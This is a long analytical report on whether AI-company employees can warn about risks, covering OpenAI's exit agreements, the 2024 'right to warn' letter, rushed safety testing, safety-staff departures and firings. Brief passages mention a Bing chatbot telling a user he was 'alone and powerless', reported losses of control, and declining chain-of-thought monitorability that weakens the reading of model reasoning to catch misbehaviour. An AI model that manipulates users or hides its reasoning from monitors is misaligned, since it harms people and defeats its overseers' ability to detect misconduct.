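### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In July 2024 anonymous whistleblowers complained about OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates investments. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) first reported the complaint, based on a seven-page letter to the agency. In the letter, dated 1 July, the whistleblowers asked SEC chair Gary Gensler to enforce the agency's rules against agreements that discourage people from approaching regulators, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. One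 of those rules, Rule 21F-17(a), forbids companies from stopping people from reporting possible violations to the SEC.

According to Whistleblower Network News, the whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses had no exemption for disclosures to the SEC. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) lists two more allegations: that employees had to give up compensation Congress intended for whistleblowers, and that they needed the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities.

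The 2024 release only partly supports these allegations. Under Section 5, nothing in the contract prevents the employee from "giving information to" any state or federal agency, and the arbitration clause contains a similar exception, so this release did not openly forbid a report to the SEC. But the whistleblowers also complained about OpenAI's employment and non-disclosure agreements, which may have had different terms.

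The allegations about compensation and consent have more support in the release. In section 5, the employee waives any money from claims an agency pursues on their behalf. Section 12 requires the chief operating officer's consent to disclose proprietary information, and it doesn't repeat the exception for government agencies. A lawyer would read the two sections together, but an employee with seven days to sign might conclude that reporting to a regulator required OpenAI's permission. Section 14 requires the employee to notify the company promptly of any court or agency order to provide information.

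As written, the release let employees approach the government but restricted what they could tell the press, the public and other researchers. SB 53 protects reports to the government and within the company, so it mostly protects speech that the release already permitted.

AIWI found no public record of the SEC acting on the complaint. The complaint's most visible effect was in Congress. Five senators wrote to Altman that July and asked him to confirm that OpenAI had removed any provision for penalising employees who raise concerns. They wanted answers by 13 August, according to The Decoder's *U.S. Senators demand details on OpenAI's safety practices and working conditions* (2024).

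Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, sent his own letter on 1 August. Grassley (2024) was concerned that the agreements might be "stifling" protected disclosures to regulators, and he wanted documents proving that OpenAI had changed them, as the Portland Press Herald (2024) reported. He also asked how many employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities, which would help show how often the consent requirement came up in practice.

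In October 2024 OpenAI published its "Raising Concerns Policy", which it said was long-standing. The policy prohibits retaliation and recognises employees' right to report to agencies such as the SEC. According to AIWI, OpenAI was the only major AI company to have published its full whistleblowing policy as of January 2026. But AIWI's preliminary evaluation found significant problems with the policy, including that its protections against retaliation may be voluntary rather than legally binding. Wilson and colleagues had a similar concern about OpenAI's earlier assurance that it did not "prohibit" disclosures to law enforcement. That assurance did not clearly rule out punishing someone afterwards, and it did not appear to cover Congress. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Grassley introduced in May 2025, would make agreements that block such reports unenforceable.

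### Anthropic's agreements and the other companies

Anthropic also used non-disparagement clauses. In July 2024 an online commenter alleged that it had offered at least one employee money for a secret promise not to criticise the company. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded that the company had been removing non-disparagement terms from its standard severance agreements since 1 June, about two weeks after Piper's first report. According to AIWI, anyone who had signed such terms was free to say so, and Anthropic would not enforce them.

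The allegation against Anthropic did not include a threat to vested equity. An employee who refuses a severance agreement normally gives up only the extra money it offers, but OpenAI employees who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned. In both cases, outsiders could mistake silence required by a contract for contentment.

Less is known about the rest of the industry. AIWI cites the January 2026 AI Safety Index, in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute scored companies on whether their non-disparagement and confidentiality agreements allow employees to raise safety concerns. Anthropic received 10 out of 10 for stating explicitly that its agreements do. OpenAI and Google received 7, while Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies received 0 because they had published no such protection. The scores of 0 don't show whether those companies' contracts are restrictive.

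### How afraid are AI employees of retaliation?

There is very little data on this. Wilson and colleagues report that in an anonymous survey, AI employees either did not know of channels for raising concerns or feared retaliation for using them. Their discussion of the survey gives no sample size or method, and they left the full analysis for OAISIS, one of the organisations behind the report, to publish later. All the organisations involved want stronger protections, and employees with grievances may have been more likely to respond. The survey shows that some employees have these fears, but not how common they are.

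Of the three employees quoted, one expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal for using official channels. Another thought an anonymous disclosure to journalists might work best for an urgent concern, but would have preferred a more structured channel. The third knew of no government channel and believed that using one would have broken their confidentiality agreements.

That last belief may well have been wrong, since even OpenAI's release allowed reports to agencies. But employees who believe that a contract forbids a report will stay silent whether or not they are right. Wilson and colleagues write that even if OpenAI does mean to protect whistleblowers, it is unclear how many employees know about that intention and trust it.

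### Did the agreements hide a danger?

Nobody has publicly identified a dangerous model, failed test or other safety fact that OpenAI's non-disparagement clause kept hidden. OpenAI released most former employees from the clause in May 2024, so they have had about two and a half years to come forward.

Their silence is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the release did not free anyone to disclose internal facts. If a former researcher knew that a model had done badly on a test for help with biological weapons, that result would still be confidential under the agreement the researcher signed on joining OpenAI. In the discussion under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, Barnes argued that confidentiality agreements already cover any criticism based on what an employee saw inside the company, so the non-disparagement clause affects only criticism based on public information. If she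 is right, lifting the clause would have produced more opinions about OpenAI but few new facts, even if former employees knew of serious dangers.

Barnes had signed the release. She recalled that it probably affected her somewhat, mostly because she wanted a reputation for keeping her agreements. She said fear of financial penalties never influenced her decisions, and she had assumed that reasonable, factual criticism was allowed. Even so, she wrote that she and many other researchers had felt unable to share honest criticisms of AI companies beyond a small circle. She blamed confidentiality agreements, the companies' informal power over people's careers and colleagues, and researchers' wish to be seen as neutral experts.

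Jacob Hilton, another former OpenAI researcher who had signed, thought enforcing the clause would have made the company look so bad that the clause mainly affected how free people felt to speak. He wrote that some may have felt very constrained and others may never have noticed the clause. He disclosed that he still held a financial interest in OpenAI. Both people were willing to speak publicly, so their recollections may not represent those who were most afraid.

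Employees might also have stayed quiet without any contract. When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, the vast majority of staff threatened to leave unless he returned, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* Many of them presumably approved of the company's direction. Even those who did not had a financial reason to avoid harming it, because their equity stood to be worth millions if it did well.

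The leak to Vox gives some reason to doubt that the clause was hiding a very large secret. Former employees gave Piper documents even though the secrecy clause covered the agreement's terms, and someone who knew of an imminent catastrophe could have taken a similar risk. But hundreds of people had received similar exit documents, so a leaker would have been hard to identify. Only a handful of people might have known about a particular test result, and the company could have traced a leak of it much more easily.

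The agreements concealed their own existence, but they are not known to have concealed anything else. By Kwon's account, the threat to equity had been in place since 2019, but the public did not learn of it until May 2024. Until then, outsiders could easily take the lack of criticism from former staff as a sign that they had little to criticise.

This mattered in practice because former OpenAI employees went on to work in AI policy and safety evaluation, including at the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* argued that the public can't fully trust someone to evaluate a company they have secretly promised not to criticise. Hilton replied that most of these jobs didn't involve disparaging companies, and that he would be surprised if the clause had constrained anyone's official work. But he agreed that such agreements do more damage when the signer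 is prominent and credible, and that people in independent roles should disclose any legal obligations they have to the companies they assess.

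## What did the "right to warn" letter claim, and on what evidence?

On 4 June 2024, less than three weeks after Piper revealed OpenAI's exit agreements, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They claimed that AI companies know things about the dangers of their own systems that outsiders don't, and that employees can't safely share this information. They did not describe any of it. The specifics come from what insiders told reporters, senators and a court, mostly after the letter.

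### Who signed

Thirteen people signed the letter, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Five were current employees and eight were former employees. Seven gave their names. Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had left OpenAI, and Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda, who had earlier worked at Anthropic, was still at Google DeepMind.

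The six anonymous signatories were all from OpenAI, and four of them were current employees. No current OpenAI employee signed by name. Kokotajlo told The New York Times, in an article that the NZ Herald carried, that the anonymous signatories feared retaliation.

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known researchers in AI, endorsed the letter. They had the expertise to judge the technology's risks, but as outsiders they could not confirm first-hand what conditions were like inside OpenAI.

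### The argument and the four requests

The argument has five premises:

1. AI companies have substantial non-public information about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how likely various harms are.
2. They have only weak obligations to share some of this with governments and none to share it with civil society, and they have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight.
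3. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold them to account.
4. Broad confidentiality agreements stop employees from raising concerns with anyone except the company, and some employees reasonably fear retaliation.
5. Ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, but many of the risks are not yet regulated.

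The letter's claim about whistleblower law was correct in California. Its claim about confidentiality is broader than OpenAI's exit release supports, because the release allowed reports to government agencies, but the claim is accurate for warnings to the public.

Companies clearly have private information, but the letter's argument holds only if some of it is important enough that a regulator or the public would act on it. The signatories gave no example of a model, test result or failed safeguard that important.

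They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

- The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity or other economic benefits.
- It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
- It will support a culture of open criticism, in which current and former employees may also take their concerns to the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
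- It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The request about confidential information is the most far-reaching, and SB 53 contains nothing like it. The signatories accepted that employees should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and that they should try an adequate anonymous process first once one existed. Until then, employees "should retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public". The signatories did not say who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed.

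It is odd that the signatories asked for voluntary promises from companies they thought nobody could rely on to share information voluntarily. At least some of them also wanted laws. Kokotajlo told The New York Times that AI development needed a "democratically accountable, transparent governance structure". That August, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) urged California to pass SB 1047 and accused OpenAI, which opposed the bill, of fearmongering.

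### A warning without particulars

Casey Newton wrote in the technology newsletter Platformer on the day of the letter that anyone hoping for "jaw-dropping allegations" would be disappointed. Newton found only one specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times article, Kokotajlo's account of a test in India. Newton also noted that, according to the letter, the employees' agreements forbade them from saying more.

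That explanation is plausible, but outsiders cannot test it. An employee could have signed the letter because they knew of a hidden danger or only because they distrusted management.

The letter doesn't accuse any particular company, though some readers thought it did. Members of Congress Elizabeth Warren and Lori Trahan wrote to Altman that the group had announced they had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly", but those words come from Kokotajlo's resignation email to his team.

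### The GPT-4 test in India

OpenAI and its partner Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review new models for major risks before release. Kokotajlo said that in 2022 Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He had heard that Microsoft did not get the board's approval first. He also said the board later learned of the tests from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop a wider release.

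Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw disputed this in the article that the NZ Herald carried. He said the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that a predecessor of the safety board had approved the first GPT-4 product before its release in early 2023. OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held defended the company's safety record in general terms and did not mention India.

Kokotajlo's account was partly second-hand, but later evidence supports its main point. That evidence comes from *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. According to the summary, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, failed to tell the directors responsible for overseeing the company that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint committee's approval.

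Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, described the same test in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness, the Piedmont Exedra reported. But according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she testified that the model itself posed no huge risk. She said the company needed to set "strong precedents" while the technology was still fairly weak.

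Microsoft has also written that the joint board's process dates from 2021 and that GPT-4 went through it. This is compatible with Campbell's testimony if the review came after the test in India and before the public launch. So the unapproved test very probably happened. The further claim, that the safety board knew and did nothing, depends on Kokotajlo's account.

The known effects on users were unpleasant but not catastrophic. Fortune (2023) described a Microsoft chatbot telling a user in India named Gupta that no one would listen to or believe a complaint, and that Gupta was "alone and powerless". Gupta may not have been talking to GPT-4, because Microsoft told Semafor in 2023 that it had been testing a chat feature based on earlier models in India since late 2020.

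### The week of tests before GPT-4o

OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 was the first big chance to use the company's new preparedness protocol, a set of tests for catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. Three people familiar with the matter told The Washington Post that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the tests to meet the launch date. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. The article, which the Sun Journal carried, also reported that the company had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began.

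OpenAI confirmed much of this. A representative of the preparedness team said the tests took place within a week and the timing had been "squeezed". He said a week was enough to complete them, but that this was "not the best way to do it". Held said the company "didn't cut corners" and acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. Fortune (2024) later put the testing period at nine days, which does not affect the complaint.

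The company had taken some precautions. The representative said he and senior leaders had agreed in April that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would release an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. His team also held dry runs and booked human evaluators in several cities so testing could start as soon as the model was ready.

In a submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI described a much longer process, in which more than 100 outside testers had access to versions of GPT-4o for several months before its release. Both accounts can be true, because the outside testers worked on versions from different stages of training, while the preparedness team had to wait for the finished model. But OpenAI's description does not mention that the company squeezed its catastrophic-risk tests into about a week.

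Employees expected GPT-4o to pass, and none of the people who spoke to The Washington Post identified a dangerous ability that the tests had missed. They were concerned about what would happen when a more dangerous model had to be tested under the same kind of deadline. OpenAI promised to allow more time in future, but it doesn't seem to have done so. It later gave evaluators only days to test new models, sometimes less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which cited the Financial Times. Evaluators had six months to test GPT-4.

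### The 2023 break-in

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff about the breach at a company-wide meeting in April 2023, but did not tell the public, the FBI or other law enforcement. The New York Times first reported the details in July 2024, relying on two anonymous sources, and The Star republished the article as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

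The two sources said the executives stayed quiet because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The executives also believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government, so they did not consider the theft a threat to national security.

After the break-in, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on preventing serious harm from future AI systems, sent OpenAI's board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024, and its spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, said the concerns he had raised were not the reason. She disagreed with many of his later claims about the company's work, but in the remarks the newspaper printed, she did not deny the break-in.

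The hacker took conversations about technology, not a working model, and few experts at the time thought even a stolen model would be very dangerous. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the newspaper that the theft of her company's latest model would "probably not" do great harm to society.

This episode fits the signatories' argument best. Everyone at the April meeting knew about the break-in, but the public didn't learn the details until more than a year later. That doesn't prove contracts kept the staff quiet, since many may have agreed with the executives that the matter was minor.

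### Saunders's testimony to the Senate

William Saunders worked at OpenAI for three years, researching ways to understand and control AI systems, and resigned in February 2024. On 17 September he testified under oath before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee, so he risked prosecution if he lied (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*).

His most serious allegation, in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), was that for long periods OpenAI had vulnerabilities that would have let him "or hundreds of other engineers" bypass access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He gave no dates and did not claim that anyone had done so. If he was right, this was a greater danger than the 2023 break-in, because someone who stole the model could run it without any of OpenAI's safeguards.

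Nobody has publicly confirmed the vulnerabilities. OpenAI's head of security, Matt Knight, had told The New York Times in July that the company "started investing in security years before ChatGPT", but that does not settle whether the flaws existed. Saunders had worked inside the systems he described, so his account deserves some weight, but it is only one person's.

He also testified that OpenAI had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor" in testing for dangerous abilities, although he credited the company with pioneering some of those tests. He gave the senators no example, but the hurried testing of GPT-4o fits this claim.

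Saunders also warned about o1, which OpenAI had announced a few days earlier. He called it the first system to show steps towards biological weapons risk, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. He had left the company seven months before, so he was probably giving an expert's interpretation of public information, not reporting something he had learned while working there.

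Saunders asked for a clear point of contact for insiders and legal protection for those who use it. He also wanted mandatory third-party testing with shared results, so he did not see employee reports as a substitute for requirements on the companies.

### Objections, and how the signatories answered them

The thirteen signatories were a small part of the industry, and Newton observed that most OpenAI employees seemed content and that jobs there were still highly sought after. The signatories said that others were afraid, and the small number of names could reflect either contentment or fear.

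A later open letter offers a partial comparison. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it called for the ability to slow the pace of AI development, and its signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, chief research officer and head of safety. OpenAI published a similar statement. So AI employees will sign a public letter about risk when their employer agrees with it. This makes the anonymous signatures on the 2024 letter easier to understand, but we can't tell from it how many people privately shared the concerns of the thirteen signatories.

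Some of the former OpenAI employees also had ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that gives high priority to preventing AI from destroying humanity. Critics accuse the movement of promoting doomsday scenarios. Kokotajlo put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%, and someone who believes that may consider a product launch reckless even if a colleague thinks it is ordinary.

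This is a good reason to be careful with the signatories' general judgements of OpenAI. It matters less for the claims that Microsoft skipped a review or that OpenAI tested a model in a week, which don't depend on anyone's forecast. Support for protecting employees went beyond the signatories. Their unpaid lawyer, Lawrence Lessig, had advised the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, and called employees "an important line of safety defence". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director who testified alongside Saunders, listed whistleblower protection among six basic measures for Congress.

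The objection about confidentiality is harder to answer. AI companies have commercial secrets, and some of what they know would help a thief or someone trying to build a weapon. The 2023 hacker wanted the kind of technical detail an employee might reveal while explaining a concern. The signatories tried to address this by exempting trade secrets and asking employees to use an anonymous channel first. But under their proposal, an employee without such a channel could go straight to the public, and might misjudge which details were safe to release.

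Saunders's testimony suggests that a warning can be useful without revealing much. He told senators that the company's models had been vulnerable to theft and who could have stolen them, but he did not explain how. A regulator with the power to investigate could have asked him for the details in private.

### What changed afterwards

OpenAI had already dropped its non-disparagement clause in May, so press reports about the exit agreements deserve more credit for that change than the letter does. OpenAI responded to the letter by saying that employees could already raise concerns through an anonymous integrity hotline. The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI* reported that the company also pointed to leadership office hours and regular question-and-answer sessions with the board. These channels were all internal, while the signatories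 had also asked for a way to raise concerns with regulators and an independent organisation.

OpenAI's October 2024 whistleblowing policy came closer to what the letter asked for because it covered reports to government agencies. But it lacked the promise the signatories had most wanted from companies without an adequate reporting channel, which was not to punish people who took confidential safety information to the public.

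The five senators who wrote to Altman in July raised concerns about OpenAI's safety testing and cybersecurity as well as its exit agreements (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). They noted that the company was by then helping national security agencies develop tools to protect critical infrastructure, and wrote that "unsecure or otherwise vulnerable AI systems are not acceptable".

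## What did the departures of safety staff reveal?

Since May 2024, many safety researchers have left OpenAI and a few have left Anthropic, often with a public statement. Some of them made checkable factual claims, such as how much computing power a team received. Much of the rest of what they said was judgment about a company's priorities or forecasts of how dangerous AI will become. Only undisclosed facts are direct evidence that employees know things the public doesn't. The judgments and forecasts may well be right, but an outsider could reach them from public information.

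By that test the departures revealed fairly little. The clearest new fact concerned a broken promise at OpenAI.

### The promised 20% of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI far more intelligent than themselves. The company pledged 20% of its existing computing resources to the work and hoped to solve the problem within four years (Fortune, 2024). Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI in May 2024.

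Sutskever had joined the board's vote to dismiss Altman six months earlier, but his farewell message contained no warning. He wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe AI.

Leike was much more critical. He had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's "core priorities", and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024). His team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and at times struggled to get computing power, according to The Decoder. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI closed the team and moved its work into other research groups.

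Most of Leike's statement was judgment, but an outsider with the right records could check his claim about computing power. Four days later, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited people familiar with the team who said that OpenAI had never kept its pledge. They said leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, even though its budget never came close to 20%. OpenAI did not immediately respond when Quartz asked about this. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team received around 1–2% of the company's computing power, on its oldest hardware.

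The two percentages may be shares of different totals, because OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had in 2023 and the New Yorker's figure may be a share of a later, larger amount. But OpenAI's computing power would have had to grow at least tenfold during the team's ten months for 2% of it to equal what was promised. OpenAI could also have argued that it had four years to deliver if it had not closed the team in the first year.

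So OpenAI very probably didn't meet its pledge, and people outside the company had no way to see this until insiders talked. This is a real information gap, because OpenAI was doing much less than it had announced about a problem it considered urgent. But the gap concerns the company's effort, not a known danger, and doesn't show that any model was unsafe.

### The later leavers of 2024

Fortune (2024) reported that at least eight more researchers, including the co-founder John Schulman, had left OpenAI by August 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that about 30 people there had worked on the risks of very advanced AI and that only about 16 remained. He could only guess why the others had left, but he thought people were individually giving up.

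Schulman gave a different reason. He was moving to Anthropic to concentrate on alignment, the work of making AI systems follow human intentions, and he wrote that he was not leaving for lack of support at OpenAI. He said its leaders had been very committed to investing in alignment research. His account is hard to reconcile with Leike's complaint, since both were senior people who knew the work closely, and Schulman had taken over some of Leike's responsibilities. Perhaps the support improved after Leike left, or perhaps Schulman was being polite.

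Todor Markov, another of the eight, later gave the court declaration about what Altman knew of the exit agreements. His allegation was specific, but it concerned contracts rather than model safety.

Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI in October, and the company disbanded his team, Meyer reported in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (2024). The team had advised OpenAI and the wider world on preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In his farewell letter, Brundage wrote that OpenAI, the other leading labs and the world were not ready for AGI. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. He also wanted more freedom to publish, which suggests that the company's review of research papers had limited what he could say.

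Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with Brundage, left soon afterwards. She cited changes in the company's culture and in her ability to do safety work, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI*. Lilian Weng, who led safety research, left in November and later joined a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer.

None of these departures revealed a verifiable fact about a dangerous model. Brundage's letter came closest to being useful to a regulator, because his job was to assess readiness and he had concluded that nobody was ready. But he gave only an overall judgment and did not name a failed test or missing safeguard that someone else could have checked.

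### The resignations of 2025 and 2026

Safety leaders continued to leave OpenAI. Andrea Vallone, who led safety research related to mental health, left about a year after Brundage. The Next Web reported that in February 2026 the company disbanded its 16-month-old Mission Alignment team and named its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". Achiam left in July, as did Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of safety teams. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, had also left by August. That month, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, had left after less than a year.

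Some people who left gave reasons that had little to do with hidden dangers. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in February 2026 and objected in The New York Times to the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT. Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robotics, left in March on "principle" over OpenAI's partnership with the US Department of Defense, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026). Both were protesting decisions OpenAI had already announced.

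Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, also resigned that February. His warning was too broad for a regulator to act on. He wrote that "the world is in peril" from AI, biological weapons and "a whole series of interconnected crises", as quoted in Intelligibberish's *The People Paid to Keep AI Safe Are Quitting in Droves* (2026).

The same month, two founders of Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, left with friendly farewells. Tech Brew (2026) noted that Musk made the departures sound like his decision. The founders weren't safety staff, but their exits show that a polite goodbye is weak evidence of what happened.

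#### Jacob Coxon and Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in early September 2026 with a long post on social media. "Neither company is acting responsibly", he wrote. He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake for civilisation, while Anthropic's staff understood it but were "locked in a race to get there first". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) describes replies from two current Anthropic employees who largely agreed with him.

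Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

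Machine learning researchers had made similar forecasts before. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the typical respondent put the chance of human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, or 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI. Hubinger and Marks mostly told the public what people inside Anthropic believe. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan is more concrete, because anyone can compare it with Anthropic's published methods.

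Forecasts like these can still affect what a government does. The California Attorney General's lawsuit against OpenAI quoted current and former employees who saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term." But the suit's figure of more than 80 losses of control came from OpenAI's admission to the state, not from former employees.

#### David Robinson and OpenAI

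David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI in October is more relevant to disclosure, because few people were better placed to say whether the company's published safety reports left something out. He had overseen those reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He had also led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, its rules for testing dangerous models, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026).

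In an essay for The Atlantic, Robinson instead criticised the company's method. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", finding problems and then improving its safeguards, and that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as the systems become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports that he called the culture "broken" and wanted the kind of care that nuclear plants take. One of his examples, the attack on Hugging Face, was already public. OpenAI responded that it continues to improve its safety measures.

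Robinson's essay is a well-informed judgment, more useful as a source of questions than as proof of a particular failure. A regulator could ask, for instance, how often a launch date had overridden a safety team's request for more time.

### Dismissals over contacts with outsiders

OpenAI has also dismissed safety researchers and accused them of mishandling information. These cases are harder to judge than the resignations because the company and the researchers disagree about what happened, and the documents that could settle the dispute are not public.

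In the spring of 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had written its board a memo warning about foreign spies. That June he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company had accused him of leaking. By his account, he had sent three outside researchers a document of safety and security ideas for comment, after checking it for sensitive material. He also said that OpenAI had earlier warned him over the memo, and had told him the memo was why it was firing him instead of warning him again. OpenAI's spokesperson denied that his security concerns had led to the dismissal.

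The company might have had a real objection to the shared document and still have treated Aschenbrenner more harshly because of the memo. The dispute did bring the 2023 break-in to light. Aschenbrenner alluded to it during the interview with Patel, and The New York Times reported the details a month later.

On 1 October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three more people from its safety teams: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company suspected the three of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

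Korbak, Balesni and Wang each described a different explanation from OpenAI for their firing. Korbak said the company told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job", he wrote, as Forlini reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). Balesni said the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email.

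Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave more detail in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a joint letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They wrote that Wang had received access to the recruiting inbox, had asked the IT department to remove it, and had reported herself within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message. Balesni had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and had checked with his managers. All three denied being the source of a September news article about OpenAI's models.

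OpenAI said it had found repeated violations that went beyond the work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo that the company gave to the press, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns", according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The company also said it agreed with the three researchers' recommendations, including continued access for outside evaluators. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

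OpenAI has not publicly specified the violations. Achiam, who had left in July, thought the company had explained too little. According to ifeng.com, he didn't believe safety researchers should be free to reveal every technical secret, but thought the kind of information they had allegedly mishandled mattered a great deal. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI enforced a reasonable rule or punished people for helping an outside investigation.

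The letter does include one fact that bears on safety. Korbak had been looking for the cause of a drop in "chain-of-thought monitorability" in OpenAI's Astra models. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI relies partly on reading it to catch misbehaviour, so this check weakens if the reasoning becomes less informative. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already said publicly that monitorability was "trending in a negative direction". The letter linked the problem to the Astra models and showed that OpenAI had assigned someone to find the cause.

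### How much can a resignation prove?

Whether the departures are alarming depends on how fast other OpenAI employees left over the same period and how fast safety staff left other companies. Tech Brew pointed out that turnover is not unusual at big technology firms. The safety exits of summer 2026 came during a wider change of senior executives, as OpenAI prepared to go public.

If Kokotajlo's 2024 estimate is right, OpenAI's group of 30 safety staff lost about 14 members in well under a year. Losing a fifth of its members each year would mean six departures, so ordinary turnover probably can't explain the loss. But the 14 decisions to leave weren't independent, because when OpenAI closes a team, its members have to find new work inside the company or leave, and one reorganisation can produce many exits. The estimate also comes from a single former employee who was already a critic of the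 company.

The departing employees who make news are also a skewed sample. A researcher who writes that humanity is in danger gets far more attention than one who leaves on good terms for a better job. Schulman's defence of OpenAI is much less famous than Leike's remark about shiny products. Anyone who judges the company by its best-known former employees will overestimate how alarmed its staff are.

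Many employees who stayed, however, share the leavers' worry about the pace of development. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow the automation of AI research, and Korbak and colleagues counted 394 of them at OpenAI. But we can't tell from the letter whether the signatories knew of any danger that their employers were hiding.

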